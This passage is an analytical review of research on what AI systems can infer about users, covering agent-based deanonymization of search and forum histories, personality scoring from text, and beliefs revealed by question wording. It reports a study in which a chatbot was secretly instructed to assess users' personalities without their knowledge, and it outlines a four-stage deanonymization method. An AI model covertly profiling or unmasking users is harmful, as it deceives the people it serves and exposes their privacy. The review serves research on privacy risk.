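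Pham and colleagues also tried to group anonymous conversations by writer. The results were clearly better than chance but contained many mistakes. A system would need to do the same to tell apart people who share an account.

### Identifying people by what they ask about

In August 2006, the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers for use in research. It had replaced each customer's name with a number but kept each customer's searches together. Within days, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller of *The New York Times* had traced number 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, homes sold in a nearby housing development and several people with the surname Arnold. When a reporter read her some of the searches, she confirmed they were hers. She had also searched for information about her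 dog and medical conditions, which she said she often looked up for friends. AOL withdrew the data, but copies had already spread.

The searches were revealing because AOL had kept them together. The reporters did not need to analyse her style, and a few words per search would have given them little to analyse.

An AI agent can now do much of what the reporters did. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) excluded AOL search histories in which people had searched for their own names or otherwise identified themselves. From the rest, they selected 40 long histories with recurring places, jobs, institutions or interests, and gave them to an agent with web access. The agent named ten people whose public records fitted the searches. The team had chosen promising cases, so this one-in-four rate cannot be applied to AOL's customers as a whole. They checked the names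 against public evidence and did not ask the people themselves.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran larger tests, most of them with known answers. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave an AI agent a description of each user based on the user's posts and asked it to find the person on the web. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the other 87, for a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%.

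The team also tried the agent on interviews Anthropic had published with scientists about using AI in their work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. For 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent proposed 11 names. The researchers judged nine correct but had no independent record to confirm this.

For larger groups, Lermen and colleagues used a method with four stages. A language model extracts what an account reveals about its owner, and a search finds the most similar candidates. A model then reasons about which candidate, if any, is the same person, and the method gives a name only if its confidence score is high enough. At 90% precision, it matched 68% of LinkedIn profiles to the right Hacker News account when there were 1,000 accounts to choose from, and still matched 55% when there were 89,000.

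Another of their tests found that people were easier to identify when they had discussed more of the same films in two places. They took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films, separated each person's comments in the main film forum from those in smaller ones, and tried to match the two halves using only opinions about films. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of people who had discussed just one film in both places, 23.2% of those who had discussed five to nine, and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

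Lermen and colleagues warn that their test profiles are probably easier to identify than most. People who link a forum account to LinkedIn may not have cared about anonymity, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would. The researchers argue that real attackers would identify fewer people but could keep the same precision by not guessing when unsure.

That argument is weaker when few people have a match to find. The researchers estimate that at 90% precision they could still identify about 9% of the people who have a match, even if only one account in 10,000 had one. To do this, the method could wrongly match no more than about one in a million accounts that have no match. The test included only 5,000 such accounts, far too few to show an error rate that low.

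### How much information it takes

These cases can be compared in bits, a unit from information theory. Each bit halves the number of people who fit a description. Thirty-three bits are enough to single out one of the roughly 8.2 billion people on Earth, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Singling out one of 89,000 Hacker News accounts takes about 16 bits, and singling out one member of a team of eight takes 3.

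A rare fact supplies more bits than a common one. If a fact is true of a fraction p of people, it supplies this much:

bits = log₂(1/p)

Melbourne has about 5 million residents, or one person in 1,640 worldwide, so knowing that someone lives there gives about 10.7 bits of identifying information. Their sex adds 1 bit, their birthday without the year adds 8.5, and a job held by one person in 1,000 adds 10. The total is about 30 bits, which narrows the world's population to roughly seven people.

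As with the cues about the schoolteacher, the bits add up like this only if the facts are independent. The facts must also be certain, because a guess supplies much less information. A system that starts with even odds on somebody's sex and becomes 75% sure has gained about 0.2 bits, compared with 1 bit if it were certain. Many of the guesses in the previous section were similarly uncertain.

Combinations of ordinary facts can still reveal a lot about who someone is. In another test by Ko and colleagues, GPT-5 received two of a person's film ratings, with the scores and dates slightly altered, and had to find that person among 1,000 Netflix customers, which takes about 10 bits of information. It succeeded 79% of the time.

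### When the system already knows its few readers

Suppose an oracle in a secure building answers questions from eight authorised people and has a list of their names and jobs. Identifying the questioner is easier here because it takes only 3 bits of information, instead of the 33 needed to single out one person from the world's population. If the oracle keeps a history, it also has samples of everyone's writing. If only one of the eight handles the budget, a single question about invoices may be enough to identify that person.

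Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 real ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people, with names and email addresses masked. The agent searched the web and correctly named one member. For the other conversations, it could not narrow the candidates to one person. The researchers had not told it who was in the group, so an oracle with a list of its users would have had an easier task.

Telling colleagues apart can still be hard, because most of the facts that narrow down eight billion people are the same for the whole team. The city, employer and profession might supply 25 bits towards identifying the team, but they don't help identify which member is asking. Colleagues also share jargon, spelling conventions and often the same project, so their questions may look alike in subject and wording. The remaining differences in style are small, and short questions barely show them. The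 nearest comparison is the newspaper test in *AIDBench*, which included different authors writing on the same topic. Most models failed it even with full-length articles. The developers studied by Pham et al. were also a small group, but many of them worked on different projects. None of these studies tested a handful of colleagues who ask short questions about the same work.

Weak differences become useful if the system collects enough of them. Suppose that each question is 1.5 times as likely to come from its true writer as from any one of the seven colleagues (an invented figure). One question raises the probability of the right person from 12.5% to about 18%. Five independent questions raise it to 52%, and ten raise it to 89%. The system can combine the questions only if they are linked to the same person, as they would be within one logged-in session. If the operators reset the system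 after every question and do not give it the user's identity, the probability stays at about 18%.

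## How accurately can personality be read from a person's writing?

A system might be able to infer a questioner's personality without knowing who they are. Researchers have mostly tested this by comparing a program's estimates of the Big Five traits with people's questionnaire scores. The published correlations range from about zero to more than 0.7. The differences come partly from the method and partly from the kind of text, and the text most like ordinary questions has produced some of the lowest correlations.

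### From counting words to asking a model

*Linguistic Styles* (1999), by the psychologists James Pennebaker and Laura King, became a model for this work. It compared essays by more than 1,200 students with the students' answers to a Big Five questionnaire. Their program, LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), uses a dictionary to calculate what percentage of a text falls into categories such as first-person pronouns, articles and negative emotions. Students who scored high on neuroticism used more words for negative emotions, for example, but even the strongest correlations were weak, at about 0.15.

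To turn such counts into a trait score, a program multiplies each percentage by a weight and adds up the results. It calculates the weights using writing from people whose questionnaire scores are already known. Some of the links it finds between writing and personality are hard to explain. *Am I who I say I am?*, a study of Facebook users, found that longer sentences and more dashes were associated with higher openness, and more apostrophes with lower openness.

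In a text as short as the landlord question, one word can change these percentages a lot. If the tenant had written "the landlord" instead of "my landlord", the share of first-person pronouns would have dropped from 12.5% to 8.3%, though that choice of word probably has nothing to do with personality.

Counting words from a preset dictionary misses any clue the dictionary's makers didn't think to include. In 2013, Andrew Schwartz and colleagues published an "open-vocabulary" study of about 75,000 Facebook users that had no preset categories. Their program counted words, phrases and groups of words that tend to occur together, then looked for those that correlated with each trait. Extraverts wrote "party" more often, while introverts wrote more about computers and anime. This method finds clues that nobody would have put in a dictionary, but it needs data from many people to separate real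 links from coincidences.

Researchers now use language models in three main ways. In zero-shot scoring, they ask the model to rate the writer of a text, usually from 1 to 5, and the model relies on what it learned in its original training. In the second, the model converts the text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Researchers then fit a simple formula that gives each number a weight, much as the older programs did for word counts. The third is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on texts by people with known scores.

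### Facebook posts and spoken thoughts

Many of the large early studies used Facebook posts, because an app called myPersonality let people take a real personality test and donate their posts to research. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the personalities of 1,000 adults from this collection, using each person's latest 200 posts (about 3,400 words). The correlation with the questionnaires, averaged over the five traits, was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. Both models came fairly close to the average of 0.37 that Peters and Matz cite for an earlier program trained on Facebook posts, although neither was given any labelled examples.

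Both models also rated women as more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable than men, but in their own answers, women scored higher than men only on agreeableness and neuroticism. This bias doesn't seem to explain the correlations, which were about as high within each gender as overall.

In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) used material less public than posts, which are meant for an audience. Participants either spoke about whatever was on their minds or kept short daily video diaries, and seven commercial language models scored their personalities from what they said. The scores matched participants' ratings of themselves about as closely as ratings by friends and family did in earlier research, and the average of all seven models matched best. The scores also predicted some of the participants'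 daily behaviour and mental health.

These are among the best zero-shot results, though the study was small, with just over 160 people. The University of Michigan's press release *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* says that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do, but acknowledges that the study didn't test this directly. The participants were also talking about their own lives and thoughts, so the results may not carry over to questions.

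### A high correlation from interviews

The highest figure comes from *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), which used interviews with 518 adults about their previous day and about stressful or happy events. Participants spoke almost 3,000 words per interview on average.

Zero-shot scoring hardly worked. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, did best on conscientiousness, with an r of 0.158, and its correlations for the other four traits ranged from -0.09 to 0.07. Asking it to reason step by step made little difference. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, an older model, on four-fifths of the interviews and tested it on the rest, where r reached 0.718 for conscientiousness and 0.631 for agreeableness.

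If fine-tuning makes this much difference, a company with a few hundred questionnaires could read its users' personalities far better than the zero-shot studies suggest, though there are several reasons to be cautious about that conclusion.

The test group contained only 104 people, but a measured correlation of 0.718 in a group that size still suggests a true one between about 0.61 and 0.80. The results for other traits were less reliable. When the team trained the model twice with the same settings, the correlation for extraversion was 0.389 the first time and 0.172 the second, and for openness it was slightly negative both times.

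A more serious problem is that the 518 people came from five separate studies, which had recruited firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students, and members of the local community. The interview questions differed between the studies, and firefighters talk about fires, so a model could easily identify a person's group and then predict the group's typical score.

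This could produce a high correlation without any insight into individuals. Suppose two equal-sized groups averaged 2 and 4 out of 5 for conscientiousness, with a standard deviation of 0.8 within each group. A program that recognised the group and always guessed its average would achieve an r of 0.78, but it could not tell one firefighter from another.

Zhu and colleagues do not report average scores by group in their main results, so it is unclear how much this matters, but some details fit the explanation. The average scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness were below the middle of the scale, although people usually rate themselves above it on both, and the scores varied widely. If only some groups had low scores, recognising the group would help a lot in predicting these two traits, which are the ones the fine-tuned model predicted best. A zero-shot model would have no information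 about which groups had low scores, which could explain why it did so badly.

More training data didn't help either. The embedding method's average correlation was 0.312 after training on 82 people and 0.267 after training on 414. A program learning subtle signs of personality should generally improve with more examples, whereas one learning to recognise five groups might need only a few dozen. The researchers offer a different explanation, that they did not adjust the method's settings as the amount of data changed.

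Earlier work on the same interviews adds to the doubt. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) tried prompting, embeddings and fine-tuning of smaller models, and found no correlation above 0.26. With one OpenAI embedding model, they found a correlation of 0.070 for conscientiousness, whereas the 2026 paper reported 0.476 using the same model and the same type of formula. A different random choice of test participants would not usually produce such a large gap, so something else about the analysis probably changed.

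Studies with more data have also reported lower figures. *Can LLMs Assess Personality? (2026)* describes InterviewBERT, a program that draws on more than 3 million job-interview transcripts to predict a related set of six traits. Its average correlation was 0.37, and it did best on openness, which the fine-tuned model could not predict at all.

The simplest check would be to calculate the correlations within each of the five groups, or to train the model on four groups and test it on the fifth. Until somebody does this, the 0.718 figure is weak evidence of how well a system could tell apart people in similar circumstances.

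In another experiment on these interviews, more relevant to short questions, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) varied how much of each interview a model received (*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*). With 100 tokens, or about 75 words, most correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 tokens, the best reached about 0.22. Even the shorter extract was three times as long as the landlord question. The model gave almost the same scores when the researchers ran it again on the same interviews, so consistent scores are little evidence of accuracy.

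### What people reveal to chatbots

Peters, Cerf and Matz, in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), tested how much accuracy depends on the chatbot's behaviour. They had 566 Americans each send 15 messages to a chatbot running on GPT-4. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to find out the user's Big Five traits without making the conversation feel like an assessment. For another, they told it to get to know the user as if meeting them for the first time. For the rest, they told it only to be a helpful assistant. GPT-4 then read each conversation and rated the user, who had also filled in a 60-item questionnaire.

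The average correlation was 0.443 when the chatbot tried to draw out people's personalities, 0.218 when it was getting acquainted, and 0.117 when it acted as an ordinary assistant. The researchers asked half the users to have a natural conversation and the other half to use the chatbot however they liked, but this made much less difference. Among people who used the ordinary assistant as they liked, the closest match to someone consulting an oracle, the average was 0.109. Each combination of chatbot behavior and instructions had only about 95 people, so the correlation for any single trait could be off by about 0.2 in either direction.

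People found the chatbot that was secretly assessing them just as pleasant and natural as the one that was getting to know them, and they liked both better than the assistant. The reciprocal chatbot in the previous experiments on disclosure also learned a lot about people without putting them off. The 0.443 may be somewhat high because participants answered the questionnaire straight after the conversation. Someone who has just told a chatbot that they enjoy parties will probably say the same on the form.

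Fifteen messages to a test chatbot are a small sample of what people ask in real life. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (2026), Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey collected the ChatGPT histories of 668 people in the United States and Britain, which contained 62,090 chats, or about 93 per person. They sorted the chats by topic and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to place each user in one of three groups for each personality trait.

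The model beat chance for several combinations of trait and topic, but not for all of them. The paper's main example is extraversion, where accuracy rose by 44% relative to the baseline when the model read chats about relationships and personal reflection. If the three groups were the same size, guessing would be right 33% of the time, and a 44% relative improvement would raise that to 48%. A rise of 44 percentage points would instead have meant 77%, well above the best accuracy reported in news coverage of the study.

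That best figure is 61%, according to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*. It means little without the baseline for the same trait, which is the accuracy of guessing. One trait can have the highest accuracy simply because most people fall into one group, while another shows the largest improvement over guessing. This may be why news reports disagree about which traits were easiest to predict. Desmarais names agreeableness and emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, and says the model predicted conscientiousness poorly. RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) names extraversion and neuroticism, and adds that chats about religion revealed conscientiousness.

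Being right 48% of the time with three equal groups corresponds to an r of roughly 0.45, which would be about as good as the chatbot that drew people out and much better than the 0.109 for ordinary use. The difference from ordinary use could be because the participants had months or years of history instead of 15 messages, and because the figure applies to chats about relationships, in which people describe how they get on with others. The figure is also one of the better results from a study that tried many combinations, and the best of many results tends to be lower when a study is repeated.

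Cögendez and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence so far, because they used people's real conversations. Their results suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the topic. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a marriage or a quarrel with a friend is probably revealing something about their personality. For someone who asks only about invoices and software errors, the figure of 0.109 is the better estimate, though it comes from an older model. A newer model might do better, but newer models aren't always better at reading personality. On the interviews, GPT-5 mini did worse on conscientiousness (r = 0.158) than GPT-4.1 mini had done a year earlier (r = 0.250).

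### What a correlation means for one person

Suppose a system wants to know only whether someone is more or less extraverted than the typical person. If the predicted and actual scores both follow the bell curve, the share of people it places on the correct side of the middle is:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula comes from a graph in which each person is a point. One axis shows their predicted score, and the other shows the part of their actual score that the prediction missed. With both measured in standard deviations, the points form a round cloud that is equally dense in every direction. One line through the centre separates people with high predictions from those with low ones, and a second separates people who are actually above average from those who are below. The prediction is wrong for everyone on the high side of one line and the low side of the other, and these people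 fill two opposite wedges of the cloud.

The angle between the lines is arccos(r), so the wedges contain arccos(r)/π of the people. Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula. Half the predictions are wrong when r is 0, because the lines cross at right angles, and no predictions are wrong when r is 1, because the lines coincide.

An r of 0.4 therefore gives an accuracy of 63%, and an r of 0.7 gives 75%. The table applies the formula to the main results, using the best single trait for the fine-tuned model and the average over five traits for the others.

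| Text and method | Study | r | Correct side of the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, zero-shot | Zhu and colleagues | 0.01 | 50% |
| Free use of an ordinary assistant | Peters and colleagues | 0.11 | 53% |
| Chatbot getting acquainted | Peters and colleagues | 0.22 | 57% |
| Facebook posts, zero-shot with GPT-4 | Peters and Matz | 0.31 | 60% |
| Chatbot drawing people out | Peters and colleagues | 0.44 | 65% |
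| Interviews, fine-tuned, conscientiousness only | Zhu and colleagues | 0.72 | 75% |

Most of the errors concern people near the middle, who are hard to call introverted or extraverted anyway. Extreme predictions are more reliable. With an r of 0.4, someone whose predicted extraversion is higher than 98% of people's has about an 81% chance of actually being more extraverted than average. The chance is only 59% with the r of 0.109 from ordinary use.

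Suppose an advertiser wants to reach the most extraverted tenth of the population and picks the tenth with the highest predicted scores. With an r of 0.4, about 27% of the people picked would belong to the top tenth, compared with 10% if the advertiser picked at random. These figures don't show whether messages matched to personality would persuade even the people correctly picked.

### How weak signals add up over many questions

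A system with a memory can estimate a trait from each question and take the average, so that chance errors partly cancel out. The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula in 1910 that shows how quickly this happens:

reliability of k questions = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the estimates from two single questions by the same person. It is low if each estimate depends mostly on what the person happened to need that day. Reliability is the correlation between the average estimates from two different sets of k questions.

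An estimate can be reliable and still be wrong, so a second formula is needed for accuracy. If the estimate from one question has a correlation of r₁ with the actual trait, the average from k questions has this correlation:

r = r₁ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

Suppose that r₁ is 0.10 and ρ is 0.05 (both invented). The results would be:

| Number of questions | Reliability | Correlation with the trait | Correct side of the middle |
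|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 65% |

The first hundred questions improve accuracy a lot, and the next nine hundred add almost nothing. However many questions the person asks, the correlation can't rise above r₁/√ρ, which is 0.45 in this example. After many questions, the system's estimate is very stable, but it partly reflects something other than the trait. For example, an accountant who asks about ledgers every day might look conscientious because of the job. Averaging can't remove this error because it recurs with every question.

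Peters and Matz found a similar pattern on Facebook. Accuracy rose as the model read more posts, but for most traits it was close to its maximum well before the model had read all 200, and much of that accuracy came from the first 20.

The formulas also give a rough lower limit for ordinary chatbot use. If all the errors in the free-use conversations were independent, raising the correlation from 0.109 to 0.4 would take about 16 conversations, or 240 messages. Many regular users have sent more than that. Some errors do repeat, so the real number would be higher, and the system might never reach 0.4 for a person who only asks about one subject. An oracle that resets after every question and cannot link a person's questions would stay at the accuracy in the first row of the table.

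### Errors in the questionnaires

All these studies treat questionnaire answers as the truth, but people answer carelessly, misread statements or happen to be in a bad mood. Such errors lower the measured correlation even when a program's estimates are good. If errors in the questionnaire are the only problem, then:

measured r = r with the error-free score × √(reliability of the questionnaire)

The interview study used a questionnaire with only two statements per trait. Zhu and colleagues estimated its reliability at 0.693 for conscientiousness and 0.429 for openness. Even a program that knew everyone's error-free openness score could therefore have achieved an r of only about 0.65 with the questionnaire scores. The real limit may be somewhat higher, because the statements in a short questionnaire often cover different sides of a trait, which can make it look less reliable than it is.

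This explains part of the poor results for openness, but it makes the result for conscientiousness even more surprising. Dividing 0.718 by the square root of 0.693 gives a correlation of about 0.86 with the error-free score. Peters and Matz also had friends' ratings of 68 of the Facebook users, and these had an average correlation of only 0.30 with the users' own ratings. A model using one interview would seem to predict people's own ratings far better than their friends' ratings did, which is another reason to suspect that it had learned to recognise the groups.

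People can also be wrong about themselves in ways that a longer questionnaire would not fix. GPT-4's ratings agreed with the friends' ratings about as well as the users' own ratings did, with an average correlation of 0.28. On conscientiousness, the models' and friends' ratings agreed with each other more than either agreed with the users' ratings. The models' and friends' ratings may reflect something that the users didn't see in themselves, or they may reflect the same misleading signs, such as careful spelling. There is no way to tell which from only 68 people and no record of how they behaved.

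## What do questions reveal about beliefs and gaps in knowledge?

Some of a questioner's beliefs are part of the wording of their questions, while personality leaves only indirect traces. "Why did the treatment fail?" presupposes, or takes for granted, that it did. Any direct answer, such as "because the dose was too low", assumes the same. Someone who disagrees has to say that the treatment worked, or that it is too early to tell, instead of answering the question.

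### Reading one question

Suppose a parent writes: "My son has the flu. Why hasn't the second course of antibiotics cleared it up?"

| What the message does | Content |
|---|---|
| Asserts | The son has flu. |
| Presupposes | He has had two courses of antibiotics, and he is still ill. |
| Suggests | Antibiotics normally cure flu. |
| Shows the parent doesn't know | Why he is still ill and, apparently, that flu is a virus and antibiotics don't work on viruses. |

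The parent knows about only the gap they are asking about. Only a reader who knows how antibiotics work can see the other, so a system with more medical knowledge will find more gaps in the same message. The system could also be wrong about this second gap, because a doctor may have prescribed the antibiotics for pneumonia that followed the flu, and the parent may have left that out.

Whether a question presupposes a belief or only suggests it shows how firmly the questioner holds that belief. Srikanth, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *Pregnant Questions*, compare two ways of asking about vaccines. "Which immunity injections can I skip for my baby?" presupposes that skipping some is fine. "Is it sufficient if my baby takes most immunity injections?" only suggests it, and the parent could easily drop the idea in the next message.

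For the same study, health experts wrote down the 2,727 beliefs they saw behind 500 questions about pregnancy and babies, more than five per question. False or disputed beliefs were more often suggested than presupposed, and suggestions are the hardest part of a message to interpret. In a sample, GPT-3.5 missed 53% of the presuppositions and 71% of the suggestions, though current models would probably miss fewer. Two other experts thought most of the sampled beliefs were plausible, but nobody asked the people who wrote the questions whether they held them.

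### How often the assumptions are false

*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) looked for false presuppositions in about 8,500 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One person asked, "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" Power plants don't store it, because the grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. The researchers checked whether the most popular reply to each question corrected a false presupposition, and found that about 25% of the questions contained one. Another team counted only 10% on the same forum, because it left out assumptions that were partly right.

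People go to that forum with things that puzzle them, and they are often puzzled because they have assumed something false. False assumptions seem to be less common in questions to chatbots. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) found them in about 13% of 100 questions from WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations. With so few questions, the true share could be from about 8% to 21%. The annotators also disagreed about 15 of the 100 questions, more than they counted as containing false assumptions. Still, if 13% is roughly right, a person's history of 100 questions would contain about 13 mistaken assumptions.

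The figure was lower for medical questions, where the definition was narrower. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to search 33,090 posts on a medical advice forum for cases where a clinician had corrected the patient's assumption instead of answering the question as asked. One example is a person who has found a small bump under their arm and asks for the best treatments for lymphoma. The search found 1,103 cases, about 3% of the posts. A doctor who checked 60 of the other posts found one that GPT-5 had missed, which would raise the share to about 5% if that sample was typical.

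To use such mistakes, a system has to tell false assumptions from true ones. Wang and colleagues tested this with assumptions from *Cancer-Myth* (2025), a collection of patient questions written by a language model and checked by doctors. Google's Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 93% of the false assumptions, but it also rejected 67% of the true ones. If 13% of assumptions were false, only about 17% of those it rejected would be false. On simpler factual questions, with web search, the same calculation gives 37%. A system that recorded a gap in someone's knowledge each time it rejected an assumption would therefore be wrong more than half the time.

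Some of the true presuppositions were details of the patient's own case that no model could look up, such as what an oncologist had recommended. These private facts may reveal more about the questioner than any misconception about cancer.

A system's answer doesn't reliably show whether it noticed a false assumption in the question. Sambara and colleagues found that models often answered the original question even when they had detected the false assumption.

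### Beliefs behind the choice of words

The wording of a question can lean towards what the person already believes, even when the question contains no false assumption. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) measured this tendency and its consequences in 21 studies with 9,906 participants in total.

People's search terms tend to lean slightly towards what they already believe, and most people seem to do this without meaning to. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and wrote search terms they would use to learn more. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned, for example towards the risks of caffeine or its benefits. The correlation between belief and search term ranged from 0.13 for caffeine and crime to 0.24 for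 the economic effects of coronavirus. It was 0.34 when another 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of this second group said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, and the correlation was still 0.31 without them.

The correlations are low partly because most search terms were neutral. The share that leaned either way ranged from 9% for crime to 34% for coronavirus. A search for "caffeine dangers" reveals more about someone's opinion of caffeine than a search for "caffeine health effects", which reveals almost nothing. If all the leaning terms leaned equally far, half in each direction, the correlations for the six topics would mean that a system could use a leaning term to correctly tell which side of the average belief the searcher was on 60% to 72% of the time, depending on the topic.

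These leanings lead to the narrow search effect, in which people who search in the direction of their beliefs get results that fit those beliefs, and so change their minds less than they would after a broader search. To test whether the results mattered, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to opposite searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". The two groups' beliefs then differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, depending on the topic. ChatGPT answers to opposite prompts produced differences of about half a standard deviation on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. In another experiment, 346 students in the Netherlands searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. The caffeinated drink was chosen by 52% of those who had read about benefits and 36% of those who had read about risks.

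The effect was smaller when people could use their own search terms. Among 751 people searching about caffeine, a one-point difference in prior belief predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards if they used their own terms, and a 0.55-point difference if they had to search for both benefits and risks.

The search engine or chatbot didn't have to infer what anyone believed to produce any of these results, so an oracle that answers slanted questions as asked could reinforce its readers' beliefs without profiling them. The researchers also tested a possible remedy, a chatbot that gave balanced answers. People who received balanced answers ended up with different beliefs from those who received narrow answers, and they found the balanced answers just as useful and relevant.

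Other studies suggest that how closely wording reflects belief depends on the subject. *Google, How Should I Vote?* (Vziatysheva, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,100 Swiss citizens what they would type to learn about two upcoming votes on pensions. The 6,427 usable queries gave no direct evidence that supporters searched for positive information or opponents for negative information. People who were undecided or did not plan to vote were more likely to search for what the proposals would do and how others saw them, so a query may sometimes reveal indecision better than a position. The researchers suggest that pensions divide people less than the topics in earlier studies. One of those studies, *Searching differently?* (van Hoof, Meppelink and colleagues, 2022), surveyed 1,994 people in the Netherlands. Those with more positive attitudes to immigration were more likely to use humanitarian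 terms when searching about it, but for climate change the wording depended more on how important people thought the issue was.

### Political leaning

Most attempts to infer a person's overall politics have used posts and arguments, which usually contain more opinion than questions do. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to label Americans as Republican or Democrat. Its F1 score was 0.65 when it read a single argument from a debate website, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. It scored 0.62 on 1,992 Reddit users when it read everything each person had recently written in one forum. The researchers did not test it on single Reddit comments because most were five words or shorter.

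Combining texts helped a lot. When the researchers used only GPT-4o's most confident guesses, its score for Reddit users rose to 0.80, even without forums about politics. These users had posted in an average of about 23 forums. On the debate site, the same method scored 0.69 without political debates and 0.75 with only political ones. Religion was almost as revealing, at 0.74, while music, sport, fashion and films revealed much less. Someone who asks a chatbot only about football is probably safer from this kind of inference than someone who asks about religion and health.

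The Reddit figure is probably too high for ordinary chatbot users. Lee and colleagues chose people whose comments were popular in a forum for conservatives or one for Democrats, so nearly all of them were committed partisans. The model could also assign only two labels, but many people who ask questions are independents or have no strong political views.

Much of the evidence linking searches to politics comes from state-level data, so it has the same weakness as the Bing study when applied to individuals. After the 2020 US election, Leung and Urminsky found that the more Republican a state's vote, the more its residents searched for "Trump won" rather than "Biden won", with a correlation of 0.53. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) found a similar pattern for other politically slanted terms. But a study of individual Americans' searches, which Vziatysheva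 and colleagues review, found that openly partisan wording was very rare and did not always match the searcher's own politics.

### Predicting what someone knows

A question usually shows that someone lacks a piece of information or isn't sure of it. Working out what else they don't know is much harder. Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge*, tried to do this with the Google histories of 316 adults in Germany, most of them young and well educated. They downloaded the German text of the pages each person had visited, which averaged about 3.2 million tokens (words or parts of words) per person. The participants also answered 36 general-knowledge questions with four options each.

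For each quiz question, a program found the five most relevant passages from the person's pages. It gave them to Qwen3-1.7B, a very small language model, with instructions to answer from those passages or, failing that, from the interests they showed. The model chose the same answer as the person 31% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. In a test of whether it could predict which questions each person would get right or wrong, the model was correct 54% of the time. Predicting that everyone would get every question right would have been correct 64% of the time, because the participants' average score was 64%.

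Wigbels and colleagues interpret the 31% match rate as the first evidence that such histories contain information about what an individual knows. But random guessing is too weak a baseline. People were right 64% of the time, so a program that always gave the correct answer would have matched them 64% of the time without any information about them. The same small model answered 67% of the questions correctly before it received anyone's pages. If its mistakes were unrelated to the participants' mistakes, it would have matched their answers about 47% of the time. The passages seem to have disrupted the model's answers more than they informed it about the person.

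A comparison with larger models supports this. Mistral-7B, which has about four times as many parameters, matched people's answers 60% of the time when given the pages they had browsed and 61% without them. None of the five models compared predicted right and wrong answers better than assuming that people are always right. Current leading models are far larger but might not do better with this method, because a model that already gives the right answer is unlikely to change it when given someone's browsing history.

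The small model was also badly overconfident. Its typical probability for the answer a person chose was about 0.2%, compared with 25% if it had treated all the options as equally likely. More data may help. Among the 95 people with the longest histories, predictions of right and wrong answers improved as the amount of text grew (r = 0.36), but this relationship did not appear across all 316 people, so it needs another test.

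Visited pages are also poor evidence of what someone doesn't know. Someone whose history has no pages about mitosis may have learned about it in school or may never have heard of it. Someone who has read a page about it may have learned it or may be relying on finding it again. The study did not use people's Google queries. A search for "what is mitosis" would have been more direct evidence of a gap, at least until the person read the answer.

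A system that answers questions has a record of what the person didn't know, from the question, and what it told them, from its reply. Only a follow-up question would show how the person took the reply.

### Belief, curiosity or somebody else's question

Someone who asks "Why is nuclear power so dangerous?" may believe that it is, or may be a student with an essay to write, a supporter preparing for a debate, or someone whose neighbour keeps saying so. In every case the question presupposes that nuclear power is dangerous, but only the first person believes it.

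A question's wording is weaker evidence of what people believe when some of them ask it for reasons unrelated to their views. Suppose half of a system's users oppose nuclear power and, among people asking because of their own views, opponents are four times as likely as supporters to use a particular wording. Someone who uses that wording because of their own views has an 80% chance of being an opponent. If a third of the people who use it are writing an essay or have another reason unrelated to their views, the probability for everyone who uses it falls to 70%.

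People can be interested in something without approving of it. *Personal Preferences When Searching for Political Information*, a study that surveyed 1,863 Germans and tracked their web browsing, found that both liking and disliking a politician predicted searching for them. A system that counted these searches as support would mistake many opponents for supporters.

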